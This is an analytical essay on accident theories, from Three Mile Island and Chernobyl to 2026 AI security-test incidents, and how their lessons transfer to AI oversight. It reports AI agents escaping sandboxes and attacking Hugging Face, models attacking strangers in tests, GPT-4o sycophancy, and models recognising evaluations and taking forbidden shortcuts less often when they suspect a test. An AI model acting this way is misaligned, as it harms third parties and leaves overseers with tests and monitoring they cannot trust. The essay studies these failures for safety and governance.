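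Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". After the incidents it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Partners who run such tests with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirming that the task is solvable, stating what is off limits and monitoring the model as it works.

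In September Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. METR appears to have published no findings on either set of incidents by early December, so most of what is known about them still comes from the organisations that ran the tests and the company that made the main model.

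## Which theory of accidents fits the cases

Anthropic and the Soviet delegation on Chernobyl each first gave an explanation that later evidence largely overturned. People who explain an accident usually start from a general idea of how accidents happen. Since 1979, researchers have mostly argued over four such ideas. Depending on which is right, a society should give up some technologies, copy the habits of organisations that run them safely, watch for gradual slippage, or redesign the controls.

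### Three Mile Island, 1979

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down but, like the reactors at Fukushima, it kept producing heat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) and Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describe what happened next:

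- Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed after a routine test, so their water could not get through.
- Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.
- A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
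- Water in the core turned to steam. This raised the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure, even though the core was running dry. No instrument measured the water in the core itself.
- Emergency pumps came on automatically. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

Over 100 alarms went off, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. Roughly half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactive material.

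Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, for example, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other manufacturers' designs.

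In a system with both properties, Perrow argued, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the way the system is built, not because it happens often. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and operators could have handled any one of the four by itself.

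Perrow thought that trying harder would not solve the problem. Extra safeguards make a system more complex, and sometimes they cause the accident. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to a reactor in Michigan for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage, because tight coupling requires fast, centralised decisions while complexity requires people on the spot to be free to work out what is happening. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

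### A warning that never left the office

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They escaped serious damage because the reactor was running at 9% power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo passed from office to office. When one engineer finally asked a manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay" and hurried off, leaving the engineer unsure what he meant. The company sent no warning until shortly after the core melted at Three Mile Island, more than a year after the first memo.

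Hopkins (2001) concluded in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not, and that management failures readily explain the accident. Much in the commission's findings supports him. The commission found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It also found that a 1974 government study had estimated such accidents to be likely enough that the industry should have expected one by 1979.

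Perrow replied that only hindsight shows which warnings mattered, since plants sent the regulator some 2,000 incident reports a year. Babcock & Wilcox's experts had disagreed about the memo because some feared that full cooling would overfill the pressurizer. The new instructions proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months after the accident, and the company changed them to something closer to the old ones.

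This defence is stronger than it first appears, because it shows that the right instruction was not obvious even afterwards. But the accident was still foreseeable, since engineers had described the sequence in advance and knew that it had already happened once. It may have been a normal accident for the operators, but not for the manufacturer, which had left a memo about the problem unanswered.

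### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) drew on field research in American air traffic control, on the Navy's aircraft carriers, and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. They argued that these organisations were far more reliable than theory predicted.

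The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later reduced the explanation to five habits. According to *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 summary of the research, their members look for small signs of failure, avoid convenient simplifications, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

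Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Habits cannot explain the whole drop, because the Navy had far fewer aircraft by 2015 and had also introduced angled flight decks and better landing aids.

The engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues, made the main objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The researchers had chosen these organisations because they were safe. Studying only safe organisations cannot show which habits made them safe, or whether unsafe organisations have the same habits.

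The organisations the researchers chose also had an easier task than most. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. A sailor who calls off a landing on a carrier nearly always makes things safer, so he does not need to know what is happening elsewhere, but a pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another plane.

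The definition of high reliability is also a problem. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley group, suggested counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that almost any organisation passes this test. An airline that made 100 flights a day and crashed once a year would pass, because it would complete about 36,500 flights a year safely, but it would be too dangerous to fly with.

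One of their criticisms seems too strong. They take the Berkeley group's remark that these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of their technology to mean that the systems are simple. But Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that nobody on or off a carrier can know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. A carrier's crew may understand each machine well and still depend on thousands of people coordinating their work.

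### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons as his test case because the theory that is optimistic about organisations should hold there. The military had ample money and strict discipline, and nobody disputed that it had to avoid an accidental nuclear war. If Sagan had found few near misses, even in secret archives, that would have counted against Perrow's theory.

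He found many. Three come from four days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war:

- A guard in Minnesota shot at somebody climbing a fence. At a base in Wisconsin, the resulting alarm signalled that war had begun instead of warning of an intruder. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
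- An American spy plane strayed over Siberia on a routine flight that nobody had thought to cancel. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, but it turned back in time.
- Radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody inserted a training tape that simulated an attack. They reported a missile heading for Florida, and recognised the mistake only after no explosion followed.

Purcell, in a review of *The Limits of Safety*, notes that Sagan also examined the 1968 crash of a bomber near Thule, Greenland. The bomber was patrolling near the early-warning radar at Thule, partly so that commanders could tell whether the radar had broken down or been destroyed. It caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded at the base, the blast would have destroyed the radar and its backup together, and could have looked like the start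 of a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. According to a summary of his research, he also argued that the narrow interests of these organisations' members limit how much they learn from accidents and near misses. For example, an officer whose unit nearly started a war has little to gain from describing the incident in full.

Leveson and colleagues doubted that this settles the argument, because the same episodes could show either how lucky everyone was or how well the system's defences worked. One way to choose between these readings is to ask what ended each near miss. If a safeguard worked as its designers intended, the episode supports the second reading. In the three cases from 1962, an officer's improvisation, the restraint of Soviet pilots and the passing of time helped end the danger. None of these was a designed barrier, so the first reading,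 which is Sagan's, seems better. He gave strong evidence that discipline and money are not enough to ensure safety. But no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so he did not show that such an accident is inevitable.

### What would prove Perrow wrong

"Inevitable" is a slippery claim. Any accident with a fixed chance of happening each year will happen eventually, whether the system is a reactor or a bicycle. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each has a severe accident once in 10,000 years, the target that the IAEA's advisers set for existing plants, the chance of at least one somewhere within 23 years is about 64%:

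1 − 0.9999^(440 × 23) ≈ 0.64.

A severe accident by itself is therefore not evidence for Perrow's theory. The theory is distinctive only if it predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others, and more than safety work can prevent.

In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, and predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. No American power reactor has melted down since, but he did not define a near accident, so it is hard to say whether the prediction failed.

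There are other difficulties. Perrow admitted in a footnote to his book that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled each industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, his chart would agree with the accident record because he had drawn it from that record. Leveson and colleagues add that the chart does not even agree very well. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner but have few accidents, while mining is in a safer part and has many. (They also cite oil refineries as a safe category with many accidents, which seems unfair, since Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous corner.)

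Perrow could reply that most mining accidents come from the failure of a single component, which his theory does not cover. That reply would save the theory by narrowing its scope. By 2001 Perrow had decided that Chernobyl and *Challenger* were not system accidents either, because the people involved had made large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory then applies to only a very small category of accidents.

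### Drift towards the limit

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was more interested in how organisations change than in how parts interact. In 1997 he described people at work as moving about in a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the last there is an accident. Managers notice when bankruptcy gets closer and workers notice when their workload grows, so both groups tend to move away from those edges and towards the third, which nobody can see clearly until they cross it.

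Rasmussen's best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, capsized within minutes and killed 193 people. In Leveson and colleagues' account of his analysis, different people made decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetable without knowing how these would combine. Each decision made sense to the person who made it. Rasmussen thought that in such cases the trigger hardly matters, because another would have set off the accident.

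The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea of drift in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Drift is broader than the normalization of deviance. It includes cases like NASA's, where managers accepted damage that they knew broke the design rules, but also cases where an organisation makes a series of small savings that break no rule.

Drift is much easier to see after an accident than before one. Once people know about the accident, every earlier saving looks like a step towards it. But organisations save money all the time, and most savings hurt nobody. To use the theory before an accident, an inspector would have to measure how close the organisation is to a limit of safe operation that, by Rasmussen's own account, is hard to see.

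### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson thinks that Perrow and the Berkeley group both wrongly assume that accidents begin with something failing. In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although none of its parts had failed. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which the engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early, and the craft most likely crashed.

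Duplicating each part would not have helped, because both copies of the software would have made the same mistake. Leveson rejects Perrow's pessimism because backups are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can often make the system simpler instead, by removing the hazard, adding an interlock or separating parts that do not need to affect each other.

In her approach, called STAMP, safety is a matter of control. Engineers first write down the conditions that must always hold, such as "the strong beam never comes on with the turntable in the wrong position". They then ask who or what enforces each condition, from the software up to the regulator. Each controller acts on a model of the system, and many accidents happen when that model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the light misled the operators about the valve, and they ran the plant based on that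 false belief.

When Leveson's group used the method to model a new NASA programme, they found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2%, because rushing causes rework, and would make the design much less safe. This result comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on how well the group understood NASA.

The theory's weakness is its breadth. After any accident, an analyst can name a condition that should have held and someone who failed to enforce it, so "inadequate control" comes close to a definition of an accident. A fair test would be to have analysts apply the method to many working systems and see whether accidents later happen where they had found weaknesses.

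### The cases side by side

The table covers Three Mile Island and the main cases from earlier sections. "Not documented" means no published account shows production pressure, though there may have been some.

| Case | Earlier warning | What a test or check missed | Shared cause | Production pressure | First blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Same fault at Davis-Besse | Training covered only expected accidents | One false picture led operators to ignore the leak and cut the cooling | Partial: shutdowns were costly | Operators |
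| Therac-25, 1985–87 | First overdose | Long use did not expose timing faults | One program moved the turntable and checked it | Not documented | A switch |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Burned rings; engineers' objections | Both sides left out undamaged flights | The opening joint loosened both rings | Clear | The joint and the launch decision |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Rod effect measured in 1983 | Planners treated the test as electrical | One surge defeated the rods and the containment | Partial: the grid needed power | Operators |
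| Beijing, 2004 | SARS infections in two other laboratories | Nobody checked that the virus was dead | Belief that it was dead | Not documented | The untested treatment |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Years of talks about the pipes | Nobody inspected the pipes thoroughly | None: one leak was enough | Clear: no money for repairs | The drains |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's 2008 calculation | Risk assessment left out tsunamis | Flood | Clear | The size of the wave |
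| Atlanta, 2014 | Live anthrax sent out in 2006 | Staff read the plates too early | Belief that it was dead | Not documented | A borrowed procedure |
| Uber, 2018 | 18 operators caught with phones | Managers rarely watched recordings | Everything relied on one driver | Partial: one operator per car allowed more cars | The driver |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease | No test measured sycophancy | Users' approval shaped both the model and the trial | Partial: the trial counted daily return | Short-term feedback |
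| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Internet access in May; alert in June | Tests did not reveal the sandbox's flaws | One service linked all the sandboxes | Not documented | The agents |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | None that anyone noticed | Nobody tried the connection | A false instruction also weakened the models' caution | Not documented | A wrong setting |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | OpenAI's announcement four days earlier | Nobody reviewed an old judgement in time | None: little stood behind that judgement | Not documented | The institute's own judgement |

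Eleven of the thirteen cases had a shared cause, and nearly all had some warning. Production pressure is clear in only three. This may partly reflect who investigated, since all three had an official inquiry.

The last column shows that operators were the first to be blamed in three of the thirteen cases, which does not support Perrow's claim that they generally are. More often, the organisation concerned first blamed something outside its control, such as a wave, or something cheap to fix, such as a switch or a setting.

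Drift explains *Challenger* best, and it fits Uber, which removed one safeguard after another for practical reasons. The theory needs a change to fit Fukushima and AISI, because TEPCO and AISI changed little while the limit moved towards them, as scientists learned more about tsunamis and AI models improved. The Therac-25 fits the theory worst, because both fatal faults were in the program before any hospital had time to grow careless.

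The five habits are most useful for explaining the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had people who noticed a weak sign of failure, but it trusted a simple number over their judgment. Chernobyl is the hardest case for the Berkeley group's theory. However alert the operators were, they could not have known that the shutdown button was dangerous, because the people who knew had not told them.

Leveson's approach explains Chernobyl much better, since the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor that the designers could have corrected. It also best explains the Therac-25, the two laboratories that handled live germs as if they were dead, Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's failure to connect its own warnings. At Pirbright, Merial and the institute each treated waste much as they were supposed to, but nobody took charge of the pipe between them, almost a textbook case of reliable parts in an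 unsafe system. None of the thirteen cases conflicts much with this theory, which is grounds for slight suspicion because a theory this broad may fit accidents too easily.

Perrow's theory explains the fewest of the cases. Apart from Three Mile Island, the closest match is the attack on Hugging Face, in which sandboxes that were supposed to be separate interacted in a way nobody had planned. But OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run at any time in the two weeks after the June alert, so the system was not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Three Mile Island, the theory's main example, is still the most difficult case for it, because there was a written warning before the accident.

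### The accidents that did not happen

Every case is in this table because something went wrong, which is a serious problem for drawing lessons from it. Perrow himself pointed out that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident.

Suppose investigators study ten accidents and find that managers had ignored a warning in nine of them. Here are two imaginary industries, each with 1,000 plants, that would produce exactly those ten files:

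| | Plants that ignored a warning | Accidents there | Other plants | Accidents there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Second industry | 300 | 9 (3%) | 700 | 1 (0.14%) |

In the first industry, plants that ignored a warning were no more likely than the others to have an accident, while in the second they were about 21 times as likely. Even thorough accident reports would not show which industry was which. The warnings in the table above have the same limitation. The type of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had failed at least eleven times at other plants without causing a meltdown, so the engineers who heard about those failures had some reason to think the next would be harmless too.

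Comparisons help more than longer lists of disasters, and some of the cases include one. The same software fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 and killed patients on the Therac-25, good evidence that the hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25 mattered. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator on higher ground saved Units 5 and 6. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast and closer to the earthquake, faced a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely, mainly because its owner had built it more than 14 metres above the sea. The two plants had the same national regulator, so weak regulation cannot be the whole explanation for Fukushima.

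Chernobyl supports the opposite view. All 15 Soviet reactors of its type shared the main design faults, but only one exploded. The design made the accident possible, but something else, such as the very low margin that night, explains why it happened at that reactor.

Near misses provide more data than disasters because they are much more common. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to Perrow, American officials later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby or the right wind. Studying only Bhopal would make such releases seem much rarer than they are.

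Perrow treats this as support for his view, since a catastrophe needs many things to coincide. But that reasoning also makes his theory harder to refute, because he can explain both disasters and their absence. Wolf and Berniker offer better support. They tried to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry instead of judging them by impression, and Perrow reports that their results support his theory.

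In 2008 the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on how people react to near misses. When a space mission escaped failure only by luck, participants rated its manager much as they did after a real success. Participants who learned about earlier near misses also took more risk than those who did not. They seem to have counted a lucky escape as evidence of safety, as NASA did with its burned O-rings.

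Airlines do somewhat better. In a 2016 study, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007, including ordinary operations as well as crashes. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after their competitors' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that seemed harmless. The near miss at Davis-Besse seemed harmless to most people who heard about it, because the reactor was at low power and only a valve broke.

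## How far the older record applies to AI systems

Airlines can learn from a competitor's accident partly because they fly similar aircraft under the same rules. AI companies don't use the turbines or rubber seals involved in the Chernobyl and *Challenger* accidents, and they replace their products every few months. Anyone who applies lessons from those accidents to AI has to show that the similarities go beyond a few ignored warnings.

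### The argument for carrying the lessons over

Barkett and colleagues make a detailed case, which comes down to four premises:

- Four conditions preceded earlier disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, poor flow of information inside the organisation, and weak outside oversight.
- These conditions come from the way organisations work, whatever they build.
- AI companies now have all four.
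- Organisations with these conditions tend to drift towards serious failure, even when their staff follow the rules in good faith.

The evidence for the first premise is good. It includes *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The plane's flight software relied on a single sensor, and when the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose managers had overruled their own engineers.

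To support the second premise, Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that involved no dangerous machinery. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found in a test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. In response, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss.

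The third premise has some direct evidence, but more for some conditions than for others:

| Condition | Direct evidence from AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | An OpenAI memo in 2025 set a target for daily users | Any record of whether schedules influenced the 2026 security tests |
| False assurance from success | AISI kept a permission that had seemed safe with earlier models | A similar admission from a company |
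| Poor flow of information | OpenAI's staff saw several warnings in 2026 and did not connect them | How often this happens |
| Weak outside oversight | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies | Whether an outsider would have stopped the tests |

The fourth premise rests almost entirely on analogy. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how such drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that the resignations of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies are as consistent with companies learning as with their theory. To tell the two apart, they suggest comparing the dates and direction of each company's policy changes with outside events. A company that is learning should tighten its rules after new safety findings, whereas one that is drifting should loosen them when a competitor gets ahead. Nobody seems to have made this comparison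 yet.

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that AI is not exceptional, because the safety of any technology depends on the whole system of managers, incentives, users and regulators around it. The AUC in their title is a common measure of a model's accuracy, and they object to treating high scores on such measures as evidence of safety. One of their examples is a program that chose which American patients should get extra care, using each patient's past medical costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

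This is direct evidence about AI, though a much simpler kind than an agent. Kroll and colleagues are less reliable on Chernobyl. The crew there let the reactivity margin fall below the permitted minimum, but the paper reports that investigators found no deviation from procedure. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself. That position is hard to maintain after the security tests of 2026, in which some models attacked strangers and others in the same environment did not.

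### An agent can search for the gaps

Unlike heat or radiation, an AI agent can try something, see that it fails and try something else. The usual calculation for defence in depth multiplies the probabilities that each barrier will fail. An agent's ability to adapt undermines that calculation even if the barriers have no shared cause of failure.

Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 occasions fail together only once in a million. But an agent that can attack them one at a time, and keep its position after passing each, needs an average of 100 attempts per barrier, or about 300 in all.

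Detection matters much more against such an agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of alerting staff, who then stop the agent for good, its chance of passing one barrier is 1 in 11, and its chance of passing all three is about 1 in 1,300. The barriers mainly delay the agent, and the delay is useful only if people act on the alert, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do on 27 June. Makers of safes have long accepted this and rate many of their products by how many minutes they resist a skilled attacker with tools. Computer security and burglary are better guides to this part of the problem than reactors are.

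### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour, whereas an O-ring performs the same in a test whether or not anyone is measuring it.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model said it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on those statements would have thought that models were getting worse at recognizing tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

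AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the newest figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This is not directly comparable with the 80%, because suspecting a test is easier than identifying one correctly.

Recognizing a test would do little harm if it didn't change how models behaved. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how, or by how much, these choices changed.

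A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when researchers added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one such task.

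Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% of the time when it recognises a test:

- If it recognises 80% of tests, testers measure 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%.
- If it recognises 96%, they measure about 8%.

The model behaves the same way outside tests in both cases, but a company comparing the two results would report a one-third improvement.

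Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and false descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions.

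These results are compatible with peralice's, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. If a model's behaviour depends on what it guesses the test is for, testers cannot correct a score just by knowing how often models recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at concealing this awareness, which would make the error harder to detect.

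The older industries have at least one precedent for a system that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. An AI model can recognise tests without being programmed to, but the remedy is similar, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its evaluations and real use. This helps only with behaviour that is common and mild enough to observe safely in real use, so it can't be relied on to calibrate tests for catastrophes.

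### Evidence that expires and margins nobody can calculate

Engineers in several industries write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Boeing had five decades of experience with earlier 737s and still made mistakes. An AI company may have only a few months of experience with a model before replacing it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, since companies also change the software around a model and users change what they do with it. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one no longer holds. This rule would have been useful at AISI, where the permission for internet access had no such condition.

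AI companies also have no settled theory from which to calculate a safety margin. Physicists could calculate, at least after the accident, how much reactivity the Chernobyl rods added at each margin, but AI developers have no equation for how many warnings a model will ignore before it stops an attack. They have to find out by experiment, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that a run of successful tests can prove little about rare failures.

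Engineers can use physics to calculate a reactor's safety margins and have no equivalent for AI systems, but this difference is smaller than it looks. The physics needed to predict how the RBMK reactor would behave at low power existed for years, yet nobody did the calculation. The Therac-25's programmer had no such physics for software, but the manufacturer, AECL, could still have added an independent circuit to cut off the beam. The case for simple external limits like this is stronger when nobody can calculate a safety margin.

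### What software makes easier

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it different evidence. This is close to repeating a crash with one part of the aircraft changed, which crash investigators cannot do. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model before release, and they can withdraw a faulty version within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Kroll and colleagues agree that software is easier to trace than many physical products, because its tools save every version automatically. But developers often do not record why they made a change, and an investigator needs to know who accepted a risk and why. Withdrawing a model also works only while the company controls every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy.

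The advantage in monitoring may not last. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could deteriorate. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Even a complete log is of limited use if the reasoning recorded in it no longer reflects why the model acted.

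### The critics of the nuclear comparison

The most common comparison is with nuclear technology. Saarinen (2026), in *Invisible Risk*, finds that the risk factors behind Chernobyl, such as overconfidence and political pressure, are increasingly visible in the AI industry. Critics of the comparison reply that AI is useful across the whole economy, software is hard to detect and count, private companies lead AI development, and there is no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

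*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use the analogy and concluded that it can be valuable despite these differences. It gives researchers precise terms and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence, but the review selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it gives little indication of how many researchers think there are no such lessons.

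Most of the critics' objections concern weapons treaties and international inspections. Software is harder for inspectors to count than uranium, which is a serious problem for inspections but does not affect whether a manager at an AI company will believe bad news. Only one of the four groups of works in the review deals with domestic safety regulation, where the comparison with reactors is closest. The objection about speed does apply there, because if an agency takes five years to write a rule, the models it was written for will have been replaced.

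Reactors are also a poor comparison if AI failures will mostly be small and easy to reverse. Large internet companies already manage their services on that assumption, using site reliability engineering. Kroll and colleagues offer this practice as proof that software companies can control risk. A team agrees in advance on an "error budget", which is the amount of failure it will allow. For example, a service that must work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the team uses up the budget, it delays new features until the service is reliable again.

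This approach lets a company learn from frequent mistakes, and it fits failures such as a bad chatbot update fairly well. It fits less well if a few failures could be enormous. A company might have 1,000 failures a year costing $1,000 each, and a 1% yearly chance of one costing $1 billion. The small failures would cost $1 million a year and the large one $10 million a year on average. Yet there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that after ten years the company's records would show 10,000 successful repairs and no sign of the larger risk. If AI failures follow this pattern, the critics could be right about nearly all of them but wrong about most of the expected harm.

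### Independent investigation

In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents separately from the FAA, which writes the rules and may be partly at fault. The NTSB can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of them. Flying has become far safer since Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. Engines, navigation and training also improved, so it is impossible to say how much the investigations contributed.

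No public body has this role for AI. METR has asked companies to log incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper study, developers could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether that part caused the problem. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

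This remedy transfers well to AI systems because it depends more on investigators' access than on the physics of the technology, and because software allows experiments that crash investigators cannot do. But access is voluntary, so a company can limit what investigators examine, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Compulsory reports

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington while descending to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The other airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties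 for most unintentional violations. Pilots and others have sent in about two million reports.

That system is voluntary. Nuclear plants must report certain events, but the record before Three Mile Island shows that mandatory reporting is not enough if the regulator has no good way to identify the important reports.

AI companies now have some legal duties of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so any duty to report it would probably have depended on a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose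 models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, though it too mainly covers harm that has already happened.

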